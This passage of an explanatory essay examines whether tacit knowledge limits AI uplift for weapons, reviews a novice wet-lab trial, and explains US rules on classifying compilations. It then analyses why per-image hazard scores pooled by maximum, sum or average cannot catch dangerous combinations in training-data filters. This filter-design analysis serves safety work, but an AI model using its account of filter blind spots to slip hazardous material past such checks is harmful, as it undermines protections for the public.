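Even the complete bread page doesn't explain how hard to pull the dough while shaping it, and most bakers would struggle to put that into words. This is tacit knowledge, which has long been part of arguments about weapons.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. An article in The Independent gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

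MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of weapons designers that tacit knowledge was crucial to the work. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, they argued, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Even with the documents intact, anyone who wanted the weapons later would partly have to reinvent them.

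The sociologist Harry Collins had described something similar with a civilian laser. Other laboratories received specific instructions from the American designers, but they couldn't get the laser to work until they had a visit or close contact with people who already had a working one. The designers didn't know exactly which of their actions mattered, so they couldn't have written them down.

If this is right, a pretraining corpus full of written instructions is less dangerous than it looks, and so is a model trained on it. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* similarly argues that assessments of AI and biological weapons overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of fitting the stages of development together.

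It is hard to tell from history how much tacit knowledge mattered compared with everything else. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how essential it is. His admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs for nuclear weapons also includes material, processing plants, money and institutions that can run a large construction project. A programme that lacked several of these could fail even with excellent instructions and skilled staff, and an outsider might have trouble telling which shortage caused the failure.

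Another reply is that technology changes what counts as tacit. Revill and Jefferson (2023), in a paper first published in 2014, argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but they also warn that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts perceptions of the threat.

Video is the obvious candidate for this sort of erosion. According to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, people in laboratories learn the unwritten details by watching someone else and then teach the next person. With a video, they can watch without that person being there. Twenty seconds of a baker shaping dough can show the angle and speed of the hands and the moment when the surface tightens, details the baker may never have been able to describe.

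However, video conveys only part of the skill. The viewer can't feel the dough's resistance or hold up a failed loaf and ask what went wrong, as an apprentice could.

A video can also look realistic but teach a procedure incorrectly. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight leading video generators on laboratory instruction. The videos tended to keep the scene and objects consistent but to leave out, reorder or obscure actions that the procedure required. The models had particular trouble with longer procedures, which they often failed to complete. A classifier that recognises objects might score such a video the same as a correct demonstration, although a viewer who followed it would fail.

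### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on what novices can learn in a laboratory without a teacher comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by the non-profit research group Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials.

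A random half of the group had the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other half had the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so blocked answers probably don't explain the results.

The researchers gave each participant a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol. Participants had to work out the steps themselves and choose what to request from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

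Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Which group came out ahead is weak evidence, since one or two people could have reversed it. Hong and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around much higher success rates than they got, and they estimate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So a modest benefit from mid-2025 models is quite possible, but a very large one looks unlikely.

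Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also completed the first four, so a few people who started better could put their group ahead at every later step. The pattern is still consistent with models helping people start and make progress, even if few finished.

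Active Site notes that the chance of completing a sequence is the product of the chances for each task. Multiplying the model group's success rates on the three core tasks (69%, 16% and 18%) gives about 2%, less than half the actual rate of 5.2%. The gap is wider for the internet group, where multiplying gives about 1% and the actual rate was 6.6%. The likely reason is that the same few people tended to do well at several tasks. A filter designer who multiplied the success rates for each step as if they were unrelated would underestimate how often somebody completes them all.

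#### What the trial suggests about pictures and video

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text does, which fits the argument about video. But YouTube videos also have narration, on-screen text and a set order, so participants may have valued hearing a quantity as much as seeing someone's hands move.

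In the model group, 60% uploaded images for analysis. The true share may be higher, because that count leaves out Claude, whose records the researchers couldn't export in the same way. Uploading a photograph could in principle replace part of what an apprentice gets from a teacher, who looks at the result and explains what went wrong. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better at keeping cells alive and growing, one of the core tasks. This is weak evidence either way, because people who are struggling may upload more.

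Results from that same task count against the strong version of the tacit knowledge argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet 55% of the novices with only the internet succeeded, as did 69% of those with models. A patient beginner with videos, equipment and unlimited attempts can apparently learn some of the skill that specialists call tacit.

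The trial compared people who had access to finished models with people who didn't. It did not test what happens when a developer removes material from a model's training data. It also can't isolate the effect of video, since both groups had YouTube.

#### Wrong combinations or clumsy hands?

One core task required participants to choose the right pieces from a stock and join them by a suitable method. Only 12 people in the model group succeeded. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, so most seemed to have failed at the bench because they lacked practical skill.

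In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 used the right combination, and only 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate for the practical part was 41% when measured against those 29, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as having been able to succeed.

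So 31 of the 60 made a choice that would have failed however dexterous they were. Some of the 31 might have failed anyway, and the other 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Even so, this is a measured case in which choosing the wrong combination stopped people who had the equipment, the time and a stock containing everything they needed.

Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the errors to bad advice from the models, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. It also shows how a lack of explicit knowledge can be mistaken for a lack of tacit knowledge in the statistics. If nobody checks which pieces a participant used, a failure caused by using the wrong ones can easily be attributed to poor manual skill.

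### When a step fails

Troubleshooting is the part of a procedure for which researchers have built the most relevant tests of models.

Most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test need a picture. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for the evaluation group METR by one of the trial's authors. Participants in the trial had access to o3, but it didn't make most of them competent. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

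A test from September 2026 removes some of that help. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics experiments up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agents had to choose that step without hints about which records mattered. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent with a different but sensible plan could lose marks.

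OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, and tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss that ambiguity.

The same probably applies to training data. A corpus of published figures would mostly show experiments that worked, as a cookbook mostly shows good bread. Someone who is stuck may learn more from a forum thread in which a beginner posts a photograph of a flat, dense loaf and a stranger explains that the dough needed three more hours. A filter that scored only the photograph would miss that explanation.

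## Can harmless parts make a hazardous whole?

Each item in a document can look harmless on its own when the sensitive information is which items belong together. Officials who protect government secrets have argued since at least 1950 about whether a compilation, their term for an assembled set of facts, can be secret when none of the individual facts are.

A bakery that wants to protect the recipe for its best-known loaf has the same problem. A flour mill lists its Blend 7 publicly as half rye and half spelt, and the bakery keeps a note in its kitchen that the loaf uses Blend 7. Anyone who has both facts knows which grains are in the loaf, but neither fact is enough alone. The bakery could treat the pair as a secret, or it could just hide the note.

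### The American rule

US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its release could damage national security. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That association must meet the usual standards for classification and be "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

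Under the usual standards for classifying information, the government must own or control it, or have had it produced. An authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would cause, and the subject must be on a list that includes the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. If there is significant doubt, officials must leave the information unclassified. So however large a collection of facts is, an official has to know what a reader would learn from it that no single item reveals.

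The order still defines the classification rules, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post by the director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office about changes made in August 2026. The previous order contained the clause in the same words, which the Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows government secrecy, quoted in 2008. The Navy had just told its officials to consider classifying by compilation because so much data was on its networks and websites. The federation called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgment than ordinary classification.

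### Quist's case against secret compilations

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at a government nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that merely collecting items can't create a secret if every item really is unclassified. He started from an Energy Department rule he called the keystone principle, which forbids dividing classified information so finely that all of its components, including their context, are unclassified.

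He asked readers to imagine a classified photograph cut up like a jigsaw puzzle. If every piece were unclassified, anyone could collect them and put the photograph back together, so at least one key piece must be classified. So if every piece of a compilation is truly unclassified, and the compiler has added nothing of substance, the whole contains no secret to protect.

Quist supported this with arithmetic. Suppose releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item does 0 by definition, so the damage from releasing any number of them adds up to 0.

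He also argued on practical grounds that an adversary who can get the individual items can compile them too. Marking the government's own compilation "Secret" would then cost money without protecting any information, and it would make the classification system less credible to the people who have to follow it.

Some compilations clearly had revealed secrets, and Quist thought this meant that somebody had made a mistake earlier. The Defense Department, for example, had classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists showed trends in its secret research. If the trends deserved protection, he argued, officials should have classified the titles. In his view, officials assessing any item should assume that the reader is an expert who already knows all the related unclassified information. They would then have classified at least one of the revealing pieces.

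Quist suspected that the dispute came partly from how the two departments marked documents. Defense Department officials marked each paragraph separately, so they could overlook a connection between two paragraphs. When they later noticed it, they needed the idea of a secret compilation to correct their own markings. The Energy Department didn't mark its nuclear secrets by paragraph, partly because a paragraph's sensitivity depends on the rest of the document. Quist admitted that this explanation was oversimplified. Still, a developer who scores pictures one at a time could miss connections in much the same way.

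Officials still mark most documents portion by portion. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, each portion gets a classification level based on its own content, and any portion can determine the level of the whole document. This makes it easy to miss a secret that two portions reveal only when read together.

### What the compiler adds

The argument depends heavily on what counts as a compilation. Quist applied his rule only to bare compilations, which are existing facts in a convenient order. His examples include a table of road distances taken from public maps and a township map showing who owns each parcel, either of which a clerk could make without knowing the subject.

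In an association, by contrast, a few facts reveal something when a reader links them, as with the price list and the kitchen note. Quist accepted that officials could classify associations. He read a phrase about "the context of other information" in a 1982 order as referring to them, and he would probably have read section 1.7(e) the same way. If so, he disagreed with the modern rule less than it first appears.

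He also considered compilations that add expert judgment. The compiler of a technical handbook picks the reliable figures from a much larger number of published ones, and the writer of a review article comments on which results to trust. A baker who circled the three blends on the mill's list that make good bread would also be adding expert judgment. Officials may classify such a compilation if the expert's addition is sensitive, either by itself or in association with the rest.

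His own department later went further than he had. In a May 2005 newsletter, the Department of Energy told staff that unclassified facts could merit classification because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness". It also gave different instructions for marking associations and compilations:

- For an association, staff mark both of the linked portions at the level of the secret they reveal together.
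- For a compilation, they mark the document as a whole and leave its portions unmarked. They also keep a written explanation, and add a warning that nobody may use the document as a source for classifying another one.

The warning makes sense because a sentence copied from a secret compilation is still harmless. The same caution would help a developer preparing examples for a classifier. If a page is hazardous only as a whole, labelling each of its pictures "hazardous" would teach a per-image classifier to flag ordinary objects.

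### Do harmless parts add up to nothing?

The arithmetic about zeros assumes that harms add, which is disputed by people who believe a compilation can be secret even when its parts are not. For example, a stranger who gets one try at a lock with a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it. Knowing either the first two digits or the last two raises the chance to 1 in 100, an increase of about one percentage point. Someone who knows both pairs will open the lock every time.

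In terms of the earlier definition of hazard, where K is what the person already has, the correct sum for slips a and b is:

H(a and b | K) = H(a | K) + H(b | K and a)

With the lock's numbers, this is 0.9999 = 0.0099 + 0.99. So harms add, as long as the harm of the second slip is measured as the harm of giving it to somebody who already has the first. Officials measure harm this way when they follow Quist's advice to assume a reader who knows everything unclassified. If the first slip is already public, releasing the second raises the chance of opening the lock by 99 percentage points, so officials should protect it.

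His arithmetic therefore works only if officials have assessed each item against everything else a reader might have, rather than alone. But that assessment is already a judgment about the whole collection, even if it results in a mark on a single page.

The second slip is dangerous only because the first is already public. If the second had come out first, the other slip would have needed protection instead. An official may therefore have to reconsider old decisions whenever somebody publishes something new.

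Unclassified items also count as zero damage only by definition. Officials must leave an item unclassified when they seriously doubt the need to classify it, so some unclassified items probably do a little harm. If each of 500 items did 0.01 units of damage, releasing all of them would do 5 units, more than one Confidential item does.

Quist was willing to add up small harms as long as each was above zero. He considered a rule under which 100 different Confidential items, each worth 1 unit of damage, would together count as Secret. The items had to be different because harms don't always simply add. Disclosing 100 codes for the same computer system, for example, does little more damage than disclosing one. He judged the rule sound in theory but very hard to use. A person cleared only for Confidential material could be given one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then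 hold Secret information even though neither report was Secret.

The jigsaw analogy also has a weakness. If someone cut a photograph into 1,000 pieces and lost one, most people could still see what it showed. Hiding the subject might mean removing hundreds of pieces, or knowing which few showed a face. The keystone principle implies that officials have to withhold something, but not that withholding a little will be enough.

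### How many missile silos make a secret?

A later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, published as a book chapter, includes a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. What about the locations of 23 silos, or of 499? If 23 are harmless, one more can hardly matter, and someone could repeat that argument all the way up to 500.

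The chapter uses the puzzle to criticise real guidance on secure communications equipment. Individual inventory reports were unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of the equipment at a facility was classified. Staff could not tell whether that meant 75% or 99%. If they chose a figure themselves, they were making a kind of decision they had no authority to make.

The puzzle shows that the rule is vague, not that it is wrong. Nobody can say exactly how many grams of salt make a loaf too salty, but too much salt still ruins it. A government could choose a limit and apply it consistently, just as a developer chooses a threshold for a filter.

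In a 1959 bulletin that Quist quotes, the Atomic Energy Commission had already recommended enforcing such a limit by classifying enough individual records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the rest. If a list of 500 silos became dangerous at 400, the government would have to protect 101 of the locations, leaving 399 for anyone to collect. Those 101 would be no different in kind from the others, but officials would have to withhold the same 101 from everyone, because people given different sets of 399 could combine them.

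### Lists of titles in court

Morton Halperin, a former official of the National Security Council, asked the council for two lists of titles of memoranda that presidents had used from 1969 onwards to order foreign policy studies and record decisions. Some of the titles were classified. The government conceded that releasing a few of the unclassified ones would do no damage, but refused to release all of them together. Its officials said that the full lists would show foreign governments what worried the president, and when.

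Halperin replied that foreign governments would only mislead themselves, because presidents made many decisions outside this system. Judge Oberdorfer (1978) sided with the government in *Halperin v. National Security Council*, finding no reasonable way to "slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still leave a list. But in a footnote he left Halperin free to request an edited document with the unclassified titles in "scrambled" order, if one existed and the government couldn't justify classifying it. He did not rule that a scrambled list would be harmless.

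The decision is weak evidence that the lists were dangerous, because Oberdorfer gave the officials' opinions substantial weight and chose not to inspect the lists himself. But the decision does show that a court took the order of the items seriously as part of the secret.

Quist thought the ruling fitted his view, because the compiler had added dates and put the titles in chronological order. His reading is reasonable if the dates were new facts that a reader couldn't get from the titles, but harder to accept if they count only as arrangement, since a clerk can sort a list by date.

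Scrambling a list protects it only if readers can't restore the order. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, many people could do this with recipes. Titles of policy papers probably contain fewer clues to their order, though a historian could date some of them from the events they mention.

According to Quist, other courts reached mixed results. In 1976 a judge ordered the Defense Department to release every unclassified entry in an index of research reports, which amounted to releasing the index. The judge did not decide whether the department had been right to classify the compilation.

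In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold ratings of its 168 major combat units, although an Army regulation described any single unit's ratings as unclassified. A lower court had ordered their release, pointing out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army insisted that it would have noticed such requests. By then it had also changed the regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential, the remedy Quist recommended.

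In 1987 another appeals court accepted that a compilation of research abstracts could be classified, but it sent the case back for more fact-finding, including whether many of the entries were also in a catalogue available at public libraries. Meanwhile, the Defense Department had replaced the publication with one that omitted some of the information. The Army and the Defense Department both defended classifying compilations in court, but both also changed how they handled the pieces.

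### The Progressive case

The best-known dispute began in February 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* sent the Energy Department an article about the hydrogen bomb and asked it to check its technical accuracy. The magazine said that Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it using only public information. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. *The Progressive* decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

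The government argued that it could censor even public information that became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", and that some of what Morland had written had never been public. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, temporarily banned publication of the disputed technical passages. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment calls this one of the few times an American court has issued an injunction to stop a story.

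The decision supports the idea that a compilation can be secret less clearly than it might seem to, because Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not available in public sources. If he was right, at least one piece was itself secret, and the keystone principle would have been enough to stop the article.

But he also gave weight to Morland's skill. Even where the facts were public, Morland had to recognise which ones were relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. Quist later described a very similar contribution as substantive value added by the compiler.

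Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large industry and many capable scientists. It could therefore be valuable to a government that already had most of what it needed, even if it was nearly useless to an individual.

He also weighed the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. A developer who reasoned this way would set a low threshold for flagging the most dangerous material and accept more false positives.

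No higher court settled the argument. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's listing for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) shows only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The government had dropped its case after a newspaper printed similar information, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. This supports the view that secrecy achieves little when other people can gather the same information.

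### Keystones and compilations in training data

On the keystone view, an image filter should find and remove the few pieces without which the rest can't be assembled. The compilation view is that every piece might be acceptable alone, so the filter should judge the whole set.

A government has to choose a keystone from what is still secret, because it can't recall a fact it has already released. A developer has more choice, because it selects the data for each training run and can leave out even a piece that is in every public library. As with text filters, this doesn't stop a user from putting the piece in a prompt.

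The keystone approach works best when the missing piece is hard to guess, easy for a filter to recognise and rarely needed for anything harmless. A particular measurement in a caption might qualify. In the bakery example, the note would qualify but the price list wouldn't, because the mill's other customers need it. Most photographs of laboratory equipment are also needed for harmless purposes, so they are poor candidates too.

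Duplication also makes filtering harder. If a piece of information appears on 200 pages, a filter with 99% recall will still miss about two of them, which may or may not be enough for a model to learn it. But removing it only from the most obviously dangerous page would leave the other 199.

An expert also has to identify the keystones, the facts that matter most to a weapons procedure. A list of these facts would itself be an expert compilation and might well be more sensitive than most of the pages the filter removes, so the developer would have to protect it.

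A filter that judges the whole does not need such a list. It only has to recognise that a page teaches a harmful procedure, without identifying which sentence or picture the procedure depends on. This can work when the parts appear together in one article, manual or video, and the developer has kept them together in the training data.

Judging items together becomes unworkable when the parts are scattered across a corpus. A billion images form about 500 million billion pairs, not counting groups of three or combinations with text. No developer can score all of those, so someone has to decide in advance which items to group. The filter will miss any hazardous combination whose parts fall in different groups.

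Scattered parts still matter because a model trained on them may compile them by linking facts from different documents. Quist told officials to imagine a highly qualified reader who knew all the related unclassified information. Few people fit that description, but a model trained on a large part of the public web comes closer. The model might also give a user some of the skill Morland needed, such as recognising which facts are relevant.

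Removing a keystone should help against a model that is good at making connections, since it can't connect a fact it never learned. But it might infer the missing fact from the others. Later models may easily infer a piece that today's models can't do without, so a developer would need to recheck the choice of keystones for each new generation.

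## Why can't per-image scores be combined into a judgment of the whole?

Several teams that build open datasets of web pages already turn per-image scores into decisions about whole documents. They usually delete the page if it contains one bad picture. The developers of *MINT-1T* (2024), a collection of about a billion documents, ran a detector for "not safe for work" pictures over every image and discarded any document with a single hit. *OBELICS* (2023) describes the same treatment for pornography. If a document has n pictures with scores s1 to sn, and the threshold is t, the rule is:

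flag the document if max(s1, s2, ..., sn) > t

Researchers use the term pooling for combining many per-image scores or features into one. *mOSCAR* (2024) tags a picture as explicit only if two detectors agree, but sets a low threshold of 0.4 for child sexual abuse material to avoid misses, even if that means more false positives. Either tag removes the whole document. The filter in *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset for Indian languages, searches each picture's file name and written description for banned words instead of analyzing its pixels, and one match removes the document.

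NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applies the same rule to the videos its models generate, so one unsafe frame makes the whole video unsafe. *VBench++* (2024), a set of tests for video generators, counts a video as unsafe only if detectors flag more than half of its frames. A long, ordinary video with three seconds of gore would be unsafe under the first rule but not under the second.

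### When one member decides for the set

The maximum rule has a well-studied counterpart in multiple-instance learning, which trains a model on labelled sets without labelling their individual members. The standard assumption is that a set is positive if and only if at least one member is. Foulds and Frank illustrate this in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* with a jailer who has several keychains and one locked door. A keychain is useful if at least one of its keys opens the door. If positive members count as 1 and the rest as 0, the set's label is the maximum of its members' values.

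For pornography this is true almost by definition, so the dataset builders' rule makes sense. Foulds and Frank give the similar case of a photograph cut into segments, which shows a waterfall if at least one segment does. A beach is different because it needs both sand and water, and a segment showing only one of them could come from a desert or an ocean. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, add the example of a traffic jam, which takes many cars, each of them ordinary.

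An image must contain two different kinds of element to count as a beach, whereas one kind is enough for a waterfall. *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (2003) introduced the beach type as the "presence-based" version of the problem, along with versions that require a minimum number of each kind. A document that is hazardous because of a combination looks much more like the beach than the waterfall.

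### Two harmless kinds of picture

Suppose pictures of type A and type B are harmless on their own, and a document is hazardous only if it contains both. A filter should then pass {A, A} and {B, B} but flag {A, B}. A per-image classifier gives every A the score a and every B the score b.

Under the maximum rule, {A, A} passes only if a ≤ t, and {B, B} passes only if b ≤ t. If both pass, the larger of a and b is at most t, so {A, B} passes too.

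Adding the scores doesn't help. The two harmless documents pass only if 2a ≤ t and 2b ≤ t. Adding these inequalities and halving the result gives a + b ≤ t, so {A, B} passes again. Averages fail for the same reason.

A more general argument covers all of these rules. Suppose b is at least as large as a, and that lowering one picture's score never raises the document's score. Then replacing one B in {B, B} with A can't raise the document's score, so if {B, B} passes, {A, B} passes too. This also rules out multiplying the scores, counting the share of flagged frames, and any other formula with the same property. A developer using any of them must flag {B, B} in order to catch {A, B}. If B is a photograph of laboratory glassware, the filter would flag a catalogue of glassware.

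Adding scores can catch some combinations. If A and B each score 0.4 and the threshold t is 0.6, {A, B} scores 0.8 and the filter flags it, while one A among pictures that score 0 passes. But two A's also score 0.8, so the sum is the same for two different pictures as for two of the same kind, and real pages often show the same kind of object repeatedly.

Adding the scores can work if they identify what each picture shows instead of measuring its hazard. If A scores 1 and B scores 10, the three documents add up to 2, 20 and 11, and a filter could flag only a total of 11. But if the filter needs to know what each picture shows, it makes more sense to describe each picture with several numbers.

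### Pooling features instead of scores

A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes a picture's content. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), add the vectors position by position, and then multiply the two entries of the result:

| Document | Sum of the vectors | Product of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| {A, A} | (2, 0) | 0 |
| {B, B} | (0, 2) | 0 |
| {A, B} | (1, 1) | 1 |

A filter that flags any product above 0 gets all three right. It needs the multiplication because multiplication is nonlinear. A weighted sum of the entries would fail because (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its weighted sum would be the average of theirs, so any threshold that passes both of them would also pass (1, 1).

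Taking the largest value in each position would also work, giving (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). So the maximum works for pooling features, even though it fails on hazard scores. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) similarly consider the average a bad way to pool scores but a possible way to pool features. If one picture scores 0.95 and nineteen others score 0.05 each, the average is only 0.095, so a long document can dilute its worst picture almost completely.

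Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average of feature vectors, with learned weights. The weights also indicate which members of the set mattered most to the decision, which could help a developer decide what to remove.

However, a model that can express the right rule may still learn a different one. Raff and Holt (2023) tested this in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* with sets of made-up data points. A set was positive only if it contained two particular kinds of point. They measured how often a model ranked a random positive set above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

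In one experiment, the training sets had only one or two points of each kind present. The negative test sets had 35 to 40 points of a single kind, like a page with forty photographs of the same oven. A network that takes the maximum over per-item scores got 0.50. A network with Ilse and colleagues' pooling got 0.48, although it had learned the training sets almost perfectly. It had probably learned to respond to the number of points instead of checking for both kinds.

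In another test, Raff and Holt added a decoy point that appeared only in negative sets during training and only in positive sets afterwards. The feature-pooling network scored a perfect 1.00 and the maximum network scored 0.00. All 14 algorithms they tried had an accuracy of 51% or less on at least one of the two tests. A badly placed threshold explains some of these low accuracies, since one model ranked the sets perfectly in the first test but still had an accuracy of 50%.

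The scores came from small models and artificial data, so they are weak evidence of how a large current model would perform. They do suggest that a test set for detecting combinations should include plenty of harmless documents with many pictures of one ingredient, because a model that merely counts suspicious objects will misclassify them.

### The same pictures in another order

All the pooling methods above give {A, B} and {B, A} the same answer. A function is order-blind if its answer stays the same however the pictures or frames are rearranged. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, worked out what every such function looks like. For items from a countable collection, which includes digital images, a function is order-blind exactly when it has the form:

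f(x1, ..., xn) = ρ(φ(x1) + φ(x2) + ... + φ(xn))

Here φ turns each picture into features, and ρ turns the total into a decision. In the table above, φ produced (1, 0) or (0, 1), and ρ multiplied the entries of the total.

The easy half of the proof is that addition gives the same total in any order, so ρ receives the same input and returns the same output for a sequence and its shuffle. Making φ or ρ larger, or training them for longer, can't change this. The harder half shows that the formula can represent every function that ignores order. In principle, then, a developer who pools features this way loses only the information about order.

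Both φ and ρ can be neural networks. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) explains that the resulting model can approximate any function that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. The theory needs more care when the items vary continuously. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) reports a refined theorem for continuous functions on sets of up to p items, which uses a total with p entries.

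A video of someone tying a bow contains the same frames as that video in reverse. A filter that ignores the order of frames must give both the same score, although one shows how to tie a bow and the other how to undo it. It would also give the same score to all 720 arrangements of the six bread photographs, although only two of them show the steps in an order that works.

Ignoring the order of the images may be less of a problem than it sounds, since readers can often put a shuffled tutorial back in order. It matters more when the same images would be harmless in another order, or when the sequence is the main evidence that someone is teaching a procedure.

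#### What position adds

The simplest way to make the total depend on order is to multiply each feature vector by the picture's position before adding. A followed by B then gives (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2), while B followed by A gives (0, 1) + (2, 0) = (2, 1). The filter still adds, but each vector it adds now reflects both the picture and its position.

A version of this applies to transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that without position information, shuffling a transformer's inputs only shuffles its outputs in the same way. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes this symmetry as an inherent property of such transformers. If a filter then pools the outputs,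 its decision doesn't depend on the order of the inputs.

Developers usually break the symmetry with positional encodings, which are numbers added to each input according to its place. Yun and colleagues proved that transformers with trainable encodings can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, provided the inputs are bounded. They proved only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it, so experiments are needed to determine how well real models use order.

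Data preparation also has to preserve the order of the pictures, because a later filter can't recover it. For PDFs, the *MINT-1T* team estimated the reading order by grouping blocks of text into columns, then placed each picture according to the text nearest to it. The team also kept only the first copy of any picture repeated within a document. If a tutorial used the same photograph for steps 2 and 5, the training data would contain it only at step 2.

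### Quantities outside the picture

Two web pages could show the same six photographs of bread, one with captions that give weights, times and temperatures, and the other with captions about the baker's cat. A filter that receives only the pictures must give both pages the same score. If a developer wanted to remove the recipe page and keep the page about the cat, the filter would be wrong about one of them at any threshold.

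A more capable model has the same problem. It might use its training and the photographs to estimate how much salt goes into a loaf, but the estimate wouldn't show whether this page states the amount. The exception is a quantity visible in the picture, for example on a scale or in a screenshot.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a large collection of captioned web images, found a related problem. Some seemingly benign pictures had pornographic or offensive text attached, and the paper called for filters that use both image and text. A text filter could have caught many of those words without the picture. The phrase "ten grams" is harder to catch because it is innocuous until the reader knows which substance it refers to.

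It isn't enough to score the picture and the caption separately and add the results. Take two pictures with scores p1 and p2, and two captions with scores c1 and c2. Suppose each caption is hazardous with its own picture and meaningless with the other one. To flag both correct pairs, the filter needs:

p1 + c1 > t and p2 + c2 > t, so p1 + p2 + c1 + c2 > 2t

To pass both swapped pairs, it needs:

p1 + c2 ≤ t and p2 + c1 ≤ t, so p1 + p2 + c1 + c2 ≤ 2t

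The same four numbers can't add up to more than 2t and also to 2t or less, so a filter that adds separate scores can't check whether a caption belongs to its picture. That check requires a model that processes the two together.

### The cost of a lower threshold

A developer could still catch {A, B} by lowering the threshold until the filter flags one of the two types on its own. The filter would then flag every harmless document that contains a picture of that type, and longer documents would be more likely to contain one.

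Let p be the chance that a per-image classifier wrongly flags a harmless picture, and suppose for now that its mistakes are independent. A harmless document with n pictures passes only if all n pass, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The filter therefore wrongly flags a share of 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Pictures or frames | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
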